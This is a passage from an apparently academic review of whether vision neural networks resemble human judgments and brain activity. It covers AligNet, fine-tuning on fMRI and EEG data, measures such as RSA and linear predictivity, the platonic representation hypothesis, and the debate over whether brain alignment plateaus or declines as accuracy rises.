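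Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted a separate transformation to each student network and left the rest of the network unchanged. This alone brought SigLIP, DINOv2 and CapPa, which had all learned from collections much larger than ImageNet, to between 60.5% and 61.5% on THINGS. Full AligNet training added only one or two percentage points more. The supervised classifiers, trained on ImageNet alone, reached only 44% to 50% with a transformation and needed full AligNet training to do better. Large-scale training had apparently given some networks the right features in the wrong proportions, and the human data mainly corrected those proportions.

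Networks can also be corrected without human data, as Mehta and Bonner showed with coarse labels from DINOv3. Networks may just need some signal about how broad categories relate to each other, and human judgments are a particularly good source of that signal.

### Fine-tuning on brain recordings

In their 2026 study of scaling, Gokce and colleagues tested whether brain recordings could raise neural alignment after extra pretraining had stopped helping much. They first fit a linear mapping from a trained network to the recordings, as in an ordinary test of linear predictivity. They then freeze the mapping and adjust the network to make its predictions more accurate. Batches of brain data alternate with batches of ImageNet photographs, so training minimises

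L = λ_img L_img + λ_neural L_neural

L_img is the classification error, L_neural is the average squared error in predicting the recordings, and the two λs set the balance.

In the main experiment, they fine-tuned a small vision transformer on one of six datasets at a time, with varying amounts of neural data. For five of the six, alignment rose steadily with more data and showed no clear sign of levelling off. The sixth, one of the two EEG datasets, has a particularly weak signal, and fine-tuning on it slightly reduced alignment.

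The gains were small, though. With all the available data, the transformer's average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535. A larger transformer improved most, from 0.539 to 0.547. Alignment was still rising at the end of the curve, but such small gains are little evidence of how much further it could rise.

How much alignment improved depended on the network and on which visual area the recordings came from. ResNet-50 and a small ConvNeXt gained little and sometimes got worse. Recordings from later visual areas improved alignment more than those from early areas. Gokce and colleagues suggest that a network's later layers can partly undo changes to its early ones, and that activity in later visual areas may be a more general training signal.

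Fine-tuning on one dataset usually improved predictions for the others, by up to 0.01 or 0.02. A control with shuffled pairs confirmed that the improvement depended on matching each recording to the right picture. Five of the six datasets use photographs from the THINGS collection, so some of this transfer could come from shared pictures. The Natural Scenes Dataset uses different pictures, and fine-tuning on its fMRI scans still improved predictions of one set of EEG recordings, more than it improved predictions of the other fMRI dataset. In that case, the improvement carried over to both new pictures and a different recording method.

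These gains are much smaller than AligNet's, but they are measured from a different starting point. A neural score already includes a fitted linear mapping, which can correct the proportions of a network's features before fine-tuning begins. AligNet's "before" scores include no such correction. When the baseline does include a fitted transformation, AligNet's gains are also small, only a point or two for SigLIP, DINOv2 and CapPa. Brain recordings are also noisier than averaged judgments, which probably makes them a weaker training signal.

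### Humanlike processing or a closer fit to the test

Training a network on a type of data will usually raise its score on that type of data, whether or not its processing becomes more humanlike. A higher score is better evidence of humanlike processing when the test differs from the training data. By this standard, the harmonizer's results on monkey neurons are the strongest evidence.

AligNet passed some tests of this kind. Its students learned from odd-one-out choices but also improved on arrangements and numerical ratings. They also became uncertain about the triplets that took people longest to judge. On the coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 to between 0.4 and 0.5, although the training never included response times. Muttenthaler and colleagues also selected cases where an AligNet student and a student of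 the unaligned teacher gave different answers. Every participant agreed with the AligNet student more often.

But all of these tests involve judging similarity, and the gains were uneven even within that task. In the ratings of objects from a single category, AligNet improved agreement for animals and cars but made no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. If so, the students learned more about how people compare particular kinds of object than about how people compare objects in general. The Levels pictures also come from ImageNet, so the students may have seen some of them with the teacher's labels.

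The same question applies to models trained on brain data. If a network trained on data from one recording method also predicts data from another, it is less likely to have merely fitted the quirks of one scanner or one group of participants. But Gokce and colleagues caution that better prediction does not show that a network and a brain work by the same mechanism.

### Effects on other tasks

AligNet often made networks more useful too, which could make human data more attractive to engineers. Given only one labelled example per category, its students were more accurate in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Every student also became more accurate on tests where the training and test images show different members of a category, such as different breeds of dog. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

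Human judgments explain only part of this improvement. With one labelled example, students of the unaligned teacher showed most of the same improvement, so the gain came largely from the teacher and the method of copying it. The human data added a small but statistically significant gain, improving results in 80 of 110 combinations. AligNet also could not replace ordinary training. A transformer trained from scratch on AligNet's labels came close to the other students on THINGS, but reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one example per category, compared with 56% for SigLIP.

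Training on human data can harm a model if done carelessly. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned networks directly on the THINGS choices, accuracy with one labelled ImageNet example nearly always fell. The networks even scored lower on THINGS than AligNet's students, which suggests they had overfitted to its 1,854 pictures. Simple linear transformations can cause similar damage, according to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), but methods that preserve the similarities between closely related images avoid it.

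Even AligNet did not improve every result. The SigLIP students became slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of objects. On the distorted patches that Kumar and colleagues used, most changes were well under a point, and one of DINO's scores fell. Fine-tuning on brain data reduced accuracy more clearly. The small transformer's ImageNet accuracy dropped from 78.3% to 76.9%, and the other four networks tested also lost accuracy.

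Whether alignment helps may depend on which judgments a network learns from as well as the task. Sundaram and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained with DreamSim, a method that fine-tunes vision models on human judgments of image similarity. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, these networks were better than unaligned ones at counting objects, finding images of a particular object, and dividing a picture into its parts.

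Human judgments can also come at the start of training. *Beginning with You* (2025) trains the image half of a CLIP model on about 20,000 human choices before training it on any captions. For each choice, a person sees a picture and two variations of it and picks the variation more like the original. Training pulls the original towards the chosen variation and away from the other, until the difference between the two distances reaches a set margin.

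People might also find aligned networks easier to understand. Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers and found that those closer to people on coarse similarity judgments were also more interpretable, while agreement on fine-grained judgments had no detectable relation to interpretability. This is only a correlation across six existing networks, so it does not show that training on human judgments would make a network easier to interpret. AligNet's student networks would be a good way to test this, because AligNet brought the largest gains on coarse judgments.

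## Tests of the measures, and why studies disagree about plateau or decline

Neural alignment levels off in most large studies, and even training networks on brain recordings raises it only slightly. This may be because more scale no longer makes networks more brainlike, or because the measures give nearly the same score to networks that are not equally brainlike. There is evidence for both explanations. Researchers can raise scores a good deal without changing a network, but stricter tests still find large differences between networks and brains.

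### Nine networks and human IT

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks with fMRI scans of 24 people viewing 62 pictures of faces, objects and places on a grey background. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million parameters. AlexNet, the least accurate, left the right ImageNet label out of its top five guesses 20.9% of the time. The most accurate network did so 4.9% of the time, which is thought to be about the human rate.

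The researchers used RSA, but they also tested what happened when they let the proportions of a network's features change. They reduced each layer to 100 components, the directions along which its responses to 3,020 ordinary photographs varied most. Each component gave its own table of dissimilarities between the 62 pictures, and the researchers combined the tables as a weighted sum:

D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w₁₀₀D₁₀₀

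D₁ is the table for the first component, w₁ is its weight, and no weight can be negative. They chose the weights that best matched human IT, then combined the layers in the same way. They always tested the result on people and pictures left out of the fitting.

Without training or reweighting, the networks explained on average about 12% of the variance that a perfect model could explain. Either training on ImageNet or reweighting alone raised this to about 20%, and doing both raised it to 48%.

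Reweighting also removed most of the differences between the networks. Before it, 8 of the 36 pairs differed by clearly more than the variation among the human participants. Afterwards, every pair was statistically equivalent by that standard. Neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy was significantly related to the match with IT. For accuracy, the correlation was −0.38 before reweighting and 0.32 after. But with only nine networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so these results do not rule out a moderate trend in either direction.

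The equivalence may also be partly due to the data. After reweighting, three of the networks were statistically indistinguishable from the lower bound of the noise ceiling, and a test with 62 pictures can hardly separate models that close to it. Storrs and colleagues accept that a better model may exist that their data could not reveal.

*Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) reports less positive results for a similar set of networks. It used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI responses. The networks could fully capture lower-level representations of real-world objects, but not higher-level ones. They could not fully capture either level for artificial objects. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because every layer that Storrs and colleagues tested also fell below the noise ceiling before reweighting. The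 result for artificial objects is more worrying, since it suggests that tests with familiar objects can miss differences between networks and brains.

### Forty-seven models and ten people watching videos

*Only Brains Align with Brains*, by Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, is the most thorough recent test of the measures. It used fMRI scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips, and divided the visual system into 19 regions. More than half of its 47 models were ResNet-50s trained on the same four million pictures of indoor scenes but for different tasks, such as estimating depth or filling in missing parts. The others included ImageNet classifiers, CLIP, several video models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, and VGGT, which reconstructs the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

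The researchers scored every model on both linear predictivity and RSA. They repeatedly resampled the ten participants to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the best model's average score in each region, and treated any model whose average fell within that interval as equivalent to the best one.

V-JEPA 2 had the highest overall scores on both measures, but in most regions several other models tied with the leader. VGGT and two versions of CLIP were among the best, although they differ from V-JEPA 2 and from one another in architecture, training data and objective. The indoor-scene networks did consistently worse than the rest, so the measures can separate poor models from good ones, but they are much less effective at ranking the good ones.

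### Comparing models with other brains

A tie is hard to interpret without knowing how high a score should be. Feather, Khosla and colleagues, in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose other brains as the standard. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. The NeuroAI Turing Test also requires that a model's internal activity differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

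Höfling and colleagues applied the neural half of this standard. They used one participant's activity in a region to predict another's, repeated this for 50 pairs of participants, and divided each model's score by the average result. A ratio of 1 means the model matches a person's brain activity as well as another person's brain does. The table gives the ratios in four regions for two of the best models. V6 belongs to the dorsal stream, which handles space and movement, and LO1 is in lateral occipital cortex.

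| Region | V-JEPA 2, linear predictivity | V-JEPA 2, RSA | CLIP ResNet-50, linear predictivity | CLIP ResNet-50, RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| V4 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| V6 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| LO1 | 1.11 | 0.51 | 1.33 | 0.62 |

In 13 of the 19 regions, at least one model reached a ratio of 1 on linear predictivity. In the other six, the best ratio was between 0.79 and 0.97. Höfling and colleagues conclude that this measure leaves models little room to improve on these data. On RSA, the same models, tested on the same scans, were still well short of brain-to-brain agreement.

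A ratio of 1 is also a low standard, because a single person's scan is noisy and therefore predicts other people's scans poorly, whereas a network's activity contains no measurement noise. One version of V-JEPA 2 reached 1.10 in V1 while explaining only about 17% of the variance there. Höfling and colleagues also calculated a substantially higher standard, using the average activity of the other nine people as the predictor, and suggest that it may be a more meaningful target.

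In the published scores, the apparent effect of model size also depends on the measure. For four ConvNeXts trained on ImageNet, RSA ratios in LO2, another lateral occipital region, fell from 0.29 to 0.22, 0.20 and 0.12 as size increased. On linear predictivity, all four explained between 26% and 28% of the variance. A study using only RSA would therefore report a decline with size in this region, while one using only linear predictivity would report a plateau. However, size may not be the cause of the RSA trend. Two of the CLIP transformers are about the same size and differ mainly in how finely they divide the image, yet one had twice the RSA ratio of the other in LO2.

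### A test of the whole pattern

To separate models that tie, Höfling and colleagues compare more than one score per region. They measure how similar one person's activity in a region, such as V1, is to another person's activity in each of the 19 regions, which gives 19 scores that form the region's alignment pattern. They then compute the same kind of pattern for a layer of a model and correlate the two.

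Suppose there were only three regions, V1, V4 and a face region, and one person's V1 had similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to those regions in another person. A model layer with scores of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05 has the same pattern at half the strength, so its correlation with the human pattern is 1. An ordinary V1 benchmark would give the same score to a layer with 0.40, 0.38 and 0.42, because both layers match V1 equally well. But the second layer matches the other two regions about as well as it matches V1, and its pattern has a correlation of −0.57 with the human one.

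The reasoning behind the test is that features become more complex along the visual system, so a good model of V1 should not predict higher regions equally well. On linear predictivity, V-JEPA 2 predicted higher regions roughly as well as it predicted V1. Its feature set may simply be so rich that a mapping can be fitted from it to any region.

Alignment patterns were consistent between people. When alignment was measured with RSA, one person's pattern for a region correlated with the average pattern of the others at 0.68 to 0.91, depending on the region. In six regions, the patterns also resembled a map of the brain's physical connections more than chance would predict. That map was based on scans of 1,065 other people.

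No model matched these patterns as well as brains matched each other. The models with the highest ordinary scores often did not have the best patterns, and V-JEPA 2 did badly in most regions. When the researchers kept only models equivalent to the leader on both ordinary score and pattern, most regions had far fewer candidates left, and V-JEPA 2 was usually no longer among them.

This is good evidence that a tie on standard scores can hide real differences, but weaker evidence about how brainlike each model is. The researchers chose each model's layer by its standard score, so another layer might have had a better pattern. They also gave the image models one video frame at a time and averaged the results, which removes any information about movement. They did not test whether patterns become more or less brainlike as networks grow or become more accurate, so the new test does not yet show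 whether the plateau would disappear under a stricter measure.

### Whether the ties could be real

Conwell and colleagues suspected that flexible mappings explain why so many networks predict the brain equally well. But networks could also perform equally well because they have learned the same useful features. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, analyzed hundreds of thousands of representational dimensions from many networks that differed in design, task and training images. The dimensions that best matched human fMRI responses were those that many networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

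If so, a larger or more accurate network may differ from a smaller one mainly in features that contribute little to the score. Their tied scores would then correctly reflect the brainlike features they share, but would not show whether their other features resemble anything in the brain.

Measures without a fitted mapping are not neutral either. *Representation Biases* (2026) points out that trained networks represent some features much more strongly than others, partly because of how complex the features are and how common they are in the training data. These biases persist across several architectures and training settings. RSA does not reweight features, so a low score can mean either that a network lacks the right features or that it represents them weakly. Storrs and colleagues found that reweighting more than doubled the variance that trained networks explained, which suggests that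 weak representation is common.

### More brain data for the mapping

Gokce and colleagues measured how much linear predictivity depends on the amount of brain data available for fitting. They kept the network fixed and varied the number of images whose recordings they used to fit the mapping, then described the results with a formula:

S = E − A / F^α

S is the alignment score, F is the number of images, E is the predicted score with unlimited data, and A and α are fitted constants. Scores rose in all six datasets tested, by roughly the same amount each time the number of images grew by a given factor.

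Gokce and colleagues report that this raised alignment more than extra pretraining or training on brain recordings did. The comparison is loose, because there is no common unit for measuring added brain responses against added training photographs. But the result means that the same network can look much more or less brainlike depending on how long the participants spent in the scanner.

The formula's predicted limit was about 0.8 for the Natural Scenes fMRI data and above 0.9 for the monkey recordings with THINGS photographs. For the other four datasets, the limit was 1, a perfect score, but that doesn't mean researchers could achieve one. For one of the EEG datasets, α was about 0.05, so halving the remaining gap would take about a million times as much data.

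The form of the mapping also affects the score. Gokce and colleagues replaced the usual linear mapping with one that uses attention to select information from different parts of the image and shares most of its parameters across participants. This raised the score from 0.801 to 0.846 on the monkey THINGS recordings and from 0.693 to 0.724 on the Natural Scenes data. By comparison, training a small transformer on brain recordings had raised its average score by 0.006. The new mapping had less than a tenth as many parameters as the linear one, so extra parameters don't explain the higher scores. On the MEG data, however, the score fell from 0.453 to 0.414.

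The height of a plateau therefore depends as much on the mapping as on the networks, but the levelling off itself is probably due partly to the networks. If scarce or noisy recordings were hiding continued improvement, the plateau should be weakest where the data are best. Yet alignment levels off even on the monkey THINGS recordings, which combine many photographs with very little noise. Gokce and colleagues also report the same levelling off with measures that need no fitted mapping, such as RSA. However, the main scaling curves use a linear mapping, and a more flexible one might still reveal further improvement.

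### Decline, plateau or rise

The same uncertainty about measures affects the disagreement over how accuracy relates to alignment. Some studies report that the most accurate networks have become worse models of visual cortex, others find no relation, and Gokce and colleagues find that alignment is still rising.

| Study | Networks | Recordings | Measure | Trend with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
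| Schrimpf and colleagues | Public networks and the team's own small ones | Monkey V4 and IT | Linear predictivity averaged with a behavioural score | No significant correlation above 70% |
| Linsley and colleagues | Several hundred public networks, some more accurate than people | Monkey IT | Linear predictivity | Decline above about 70%, among the best-scoring networks |
| Qian and colleagues | 43 public networks trained on ImageNet | Monkey V4 and IT | Agreement on information that separates categories | Decline across all 43 |
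| Storrs and colleagues | 9 convolutional networks | Human fMRI | RSA, before and after reweighting | No significant correlation |
| Gokce and colleagues | 266 networks from controlled training runs | Eight monkey and human datasets | Linear predictivity | Shallow rise above 40% |

The newest of these results is the rise in alignment with accuracy. Gokce and colleagues averaged alignment over all eight datasets for each network in their controlled collection that was at least 40% accurate. Accuracy and alignment correlated at 0.67 among 142 networks trained on ImageNet and at 0.72 among 124 trained on EcoSet. Alignment rose more slowly with accuracy among these networks than across the whole collection, but it was still rising.

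The difference in accuracy range alone could account for much of the apparent conflict between this result and the others, because 40% is far below the accuracy at which Linsley and colleagues see a decline. Suppose five networks have accuracies of 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and alignment scores of 0.42, 0.46, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50. Alignment falls after 70%, but the correlation between accuracy and alignment across all five is 0.91. Gokce and colleagues do not give a separate correlation for networks above 70%, so their result is compatible with a continued rise, a plateau or a small decline in that range.

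**Choice of networks.** Accuracy also varies for different reasons in the two kinds of collection. In the controlled one, many networks are less accurate because they trained on only a fraction of the available images. Most public networks have trained on at least the whole of ImageNet, and they differ in size, extra data and the many small changes to training that developers have found to raise accuracy. More training on ordinary photographs could make a network more brainlike, while some of those other changes could make it less so. In the survey of similarity judgments, the more accurate of the two ResNet-50s was less humanlike, which suggests that such changes can have this effect, although this evidence is behavioural.

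All the networks that Linsley and colleagues took from the TIMM library were also trained on ImageNet classification last. That stage might adapt a network's features to 1,000 narrow categories and weaken what it had learned earlier. Gokce and colleagues' 12 public networks, which include self-supervised and image-text models, showed no obvious decline. Scoring the same networks before and after the ImageNet stage would test this explanation directly.

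Linsley and colleagues' trend lines follow only the Pareto frontier, which probably makes the decline they found look steeper and more general than it is. But the focus on the frontier cannot explain the decline that Qian and colleagues found across all 43 of their networks.

**Recordings.** Differences in the recordings explain little of the disagreement between studies. All three outcomes occur in studies that use the Brain-Score recordings from two macaques viewing pictures of rendered objects. Gokce and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with alignment on these recordings at 0.70 in V4 and 0.83 in IT, across their ImageNet-trained networks of every accuracy level. Qian and colleagues used recordings from the same experiment and found a negative correlation. The recordings from face-selective areas are a separate case because they cover only 28 photographs and no other study in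 the table uses them.

The choice of measure probably matters more. Qian and colleagues scored only the next-to-last layer, so their method would detect a decline confined to the final layers. Linear predictivity could miss that decline by using an earlier layer. The ConvNeXts tie on linear predictivity but not on RSA, which also shows how much the measure can matter.

But the measure cannot fully explain the disagreement. Linsley and colleagues also used linear predictivity and still found a decline, while Gokce and colleagues found an upward trend with RSA, though a weaker one. Applying Qian and colleagues' measure to the controlled networks and to earlier layers of the public ones would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

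The results are most consistent with alignment rising until accuracy reaches roughly 70%, then changing very little. When the real differences are that small, the direction of the trend can easily depend on which networks a study includes and how it scores them. The controlled experiments make a steep general decline unlikely, and the results from public networks make a steady, useful rise unlikely too. A modest decline among networks built to top the ImageNet rankings is still quite possible. The clearest test would score every network above 70% on the monkey THINGS recordings, using several measures.

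### Prediction and mechanism

Even if studies agreed on the trend, it would still be unclear what a high score means. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), object to inferring from a model's good predictions that its mechanisms are similar to those of human vision. Höfling and colleagues write that researchers usually base claims that a network is brainlike on correlations, and rarely put those claims to a rigorous causal test.

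A correlation can mislead when several properties of the pictures vary together. In photographs, for example, most things with fur also have the shape of an animal, so a network that responds only to fur could predict the activity of neurons that respond only to animal shapes. More photographs of the same kind would not reveal this difference, but a picture of a furry chair might, because it has fur without the shape of an animal.

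One reply is that a flexible mapping cannot produce a good score from just any set of features. Storrs and colleagues tested their weights on new people and new pictures, and after reweighting, untrained networks still explained less than half as much as trained ones. This shows that training gives networks information that IT also represents, but the furry chair is still a problem, because fur and animal shape would both count as such information.

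Another reply is that researchers can experiment on the models. If they change only the training images or the objective and the score changes, they know what caused the difference. Storrs and colleagues argue that such comparisons can help explain why the visual system represents what it does, by showing which tasks and experiences lead to similar representations. These experiments answer the complaint about causal evidence for the models, but they do not show that the brain arrives at its representations in the same way.

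Höfling and colleagues largely accept the objection. A network can be useful for predicting brain activity without being a model of how the brain works, and they consider standard measures good enough for choosing a network for prediction. For claims about mechanism, they want stricter evidence, including alignment patterns and causal tests. One such test would use pictures that separate properties that normally occur together. Networks did badly on Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam's artificial objects, which suggests that current networks might not pass it.

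## Theories of why accuracy and human alignment should converge or separate

A network that recognises animals by their fur can be accurate if few other objects in its images are furry. Theories of how accuracy relates to human alignment differ mainly on what happens to such a network as training becomes more demanding. One theory is that harder and more varied tasks rule out most solutions except those that people also use. Another is that these tasks push the network towards more cues that people ignore. A third is that different networks have only part of what they learn in common, and that this part is what matches people.

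### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks with different training objectives and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner can infer what that world is like.

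The argument for convergence has three premises. The first is that every task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a hundred tasks than for ten. A network that detects only fur fails once it must also judge an animal's posture. The second is that a larger network is more likely to find the best representation, assuming there is one. The third is that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and larger networks more strongly so, which would keep a large network from learning a needlessly complicated one.

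Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. They consider a network that learns which observations tend to occur close together in time. At its optimum, the similarity of two observations a and b is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where f(a) and f(b) are the representations, P(a, b) is the probability of the two occurring together, and c is a constant. If dogs and leads appear together four times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4, plus c. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for sentences, and a vision network and a language model would learn identical similarities. Real observations lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. It is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech."

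Huh and colleagues' main evidence uses a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each image, they find the ten most similar images according to each of two networks, and count how many appear on both lists. Among 78 vision networks, those that could handle more tasks from a varied set of visual tasks agreed more with one another. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision networks about captioned images from Wikipedia. But the highest agreement between vision and language was 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is strong or weak.

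### Disputes over the evidence

That comparison used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with so few, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, a vision network might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches it to another of the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two vision networks or between two language models was still between 0.35 and 0.62.

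*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse occurs at least partly because comparing ten neighbours is a stricter test in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues agree that the test becomes stricter, but argue that identical representations would pass it in a collection of any size.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two other biases. Wide networks, which have more units per layer, can look similar by chance on measures of overall structure. Deep networks offer more layers to choose from, which inflates the score of the best one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs many times, find the score τ that chance rarely exceeds, and rescale the real score s:

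s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

Scores below τ count as zero. With s = 0.40 and τ = 0.25, the corrected score is 0.20. After correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured by centred kernel alignment, which compares overall structure. It stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by mutual nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

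Captions also affect the measured agreement between language and vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that among recent language models, agreement with vision stopped rising with ability, as measured by reasoning and knowledge tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that agreement keeps rising in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. According to *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), correcting for how consistently a model represents different captions of the same scene changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of scale.

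Most of this criticism concerns agreement between vision and language. Agreement among vision networks is much more robust. Koepke and colleagues report an RSA correlation of about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. The bias towards deep networks could still affect comparisons with the brain, which often report only the best layer. But it would raise larger networks' scores, so it cannot explain why neural alignment levels off.

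A more basic objection, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls the disjunction problem, is that similarity scores cannot show what a network represents. Two networks could agree about every photograph even if one responds to fur and the other to animal shape, so their agreement does not show that they have recovered the structure of the world.

### From agreement among networks to agreement with people

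Even if all networks converged on the same representation, they would be humanlike only if brains converged on it too. If brains do, larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that combine several kinds of data should all match brain activity better, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025).

Huh and colleagues defend the premise with the familiar argument that evolution and engineers set vision systems similar tasks. They also mention that developers often want systems that work as people do, so networks may look humanlike because of the goals researchers chose.

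Evidence from vision models gives these predictions mixed support. Larger networks match human cortex slightly better in some controlled comparisons, but the gains shrink as networks grow, and captions help in some experiments but not others. In early tests of error consistency, convolutional networks made mistakes that were very similar to each other's but quite different from people's.

The two most direct brain comparisons support opposite conclusions. *Convergent Transformations of Visual Representation in Brains and Models* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) used fMRI recordings from eight people to measure how similarly they represent the same scenes in each area of cortex. Vision networks best matched the areas where people's representations were most similar, and a simple curve relating the two measures accounted for 94% of the variation between areas. That figure is less impressive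 than it looks, because an area with a noisy signal will score low on both measures.

*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* looked instead at brain areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. After correction for noise, the median correlation between two people's responses to 515 images was at least 0.98 in all three areas. The networks' category selectivity was distinct from this shared human pattern. If people match each other this closely and networks do not match them, the extra premise is doubtful, at least for these areas. More generally, the premise would fail if broadly trained networks kept becoming more alike while their similarity to people stayed the same. That result would not contradict the hypothesis about networks themselves, but evidence that capable, broadly trained vision networks were becoming less alike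 would.

### Local intrinsic dimension

If networks and brains converge, they might share some simple geometric property. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which representations vary around a given image. A tangled string fills three dimensions of a room, but its local dimension is one because an ant on the string can only walk forwards or backwards.

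To estimate it, Yu and colleagues take an image's representation z and measure the distances to its K nearest neighbours:

m(z) = [ (1 / (K − 1)) Σ log(T_K / T_j) ]⁻¹

T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, T_K is the distance to the farthest of the K neighbours, and the sum runs from j = 1 to K − 1. The final estimate is the average of m(z) over all images. With K = 4, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an m(z) of about 1.3, while neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give about 6.3. The second value is higher because volume grows faster with distance when there are more dimensions, so most neighbours lie near the outer edge. A small K describes the immediate surroundings of an image, and a large K describes the representation more globally.

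Yu and colleagues used ridge regression to predict fMRI responses from each network, and one network's representations from another's. Most of the networks were versions of ConvNeXt, and the main brain area was the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy agreed more with the most accurate network and with this brain area. Networks with lower local dimension scored higher on all three measures, though the relationship weakened as K grew. Local dimension was lower in larger networks (it had a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of parameter count) and in networks trained on larger datasets.

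This seems to support convergence, but the evidence is narrow. The wider test, which added ResNets, vision transformers and ResMLP, used K = 50 for accuracy and agreement between networks but K = 1,000 for agreement with the brain. Yu and colleagues chose the K that had worked best for each analysis, which weakens the claim that a single local property explains all three. The benefit of size is also hard to see outside ConvNeXt. In four ResNets trained the same way, the variance explained in the body area was 21.1% with 18 layers, 22.2% with 50, 21.9% with 101 and 21.6% with 152. Accuracy also did not significantly predict agreement with V1.

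Earlier findings on dimension are inconsistent. Demircan and colleagues found that CLIP models with lower intrinsic dimension agreed more with people, but they cite research in which networks with higher dimension predicted visual cortex better. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) found no consistent relationship between neural prediction and effective dimension, a global measure of how evenly a representation spreads its variance. These results may be compatible, because a representation can spread across many directions overall while varying in only a few around each image. But Yu and colleagues do not know why local dimension should matter. Training otherwise similar networks to have different local dimensions would test whether it affects agreement with people. If agreement did not change, local dimension would be a by-product of good training rather than an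 explanation for alignment.

### Shortcuts that raise accuracy

Linsley and colleagues offer the main argument that accuracy and human alignment should separate. Training rewards any cue that predicts the label, whether or not primates use it. Photographs contain many such cues, including backgrounds, textures and watermarks. A large network can pick up more of them than a small one, and once it recognises most clearly visible objects, these cues may be the easiest way to gain the last few points of accuracy. Its accuracy would then keep rising while its resemblance to primate vision fell.

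Linsley and colleagues call this "one possible explanation" of the decline they found, and cite an early sign of it from work by Ullman and colleagues. For people, removing a few pixels from a very small image can suddenly make it unrecognisable. AlexNet and similar networks did not show this abrupt change. However, the study used very few images, and its networks were far less accurate than the later ones in which alignment declined.

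The theory correctly predicts that accurate networks' importance maps diverge from people's. It also predicts that training a network to rely on the image regions people use should make it more humanlike in other ways, and the neural harmonizer did improve predictions of monkey neurons' responses. But harmonized networks also became more accurate, so networks can gain accuracy without their importance maps diverging from people's.

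This brings the theory closer to the platonic hypothesis than it first appears. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks, and accept that a system built for one purpose may do better with shortcuts. Sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories is one such purpose. A watermark that helps with this task is no use for judging depth or matching captions. On this account, broad training should make networks more alike and more humanlike, and a final stage of ImageNet training should undo some of that.

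Some evidence supports the second half. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed less with language models after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues rank their ConvNeXts by how well they match the body area. The list includes eight networks trained on larger image collections, each with and without a final stage of training on standard ImageNet. All eight appear to rank higher without it, although the list isn't labeled to show which end is best, and the order is inferred from the finding that larger training sets helped. The decline that Linsley and colleagues found among networks from the TIMM library could therefore come partly from this final stage, which all of those networks went through.

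The shortcut theory would be less plausible if networks trained on objects with randomly assigned backgrounds, and with watermarks removed, still became less humanlike as their accuracy rose. It would also be less plausible if the most accurate networks did not depend on these cues. A gradient map that highlights the background is only indirect evidence that a network depends on it.

### Labels that are too fine

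A second argument for separation is that training on ImageNet labels rewards a network for telling narrow categories apart, but not for matching how similar people find them. The network can therefore become more accurate by sharpening distinctions that people mostly ignore when judging similarity.

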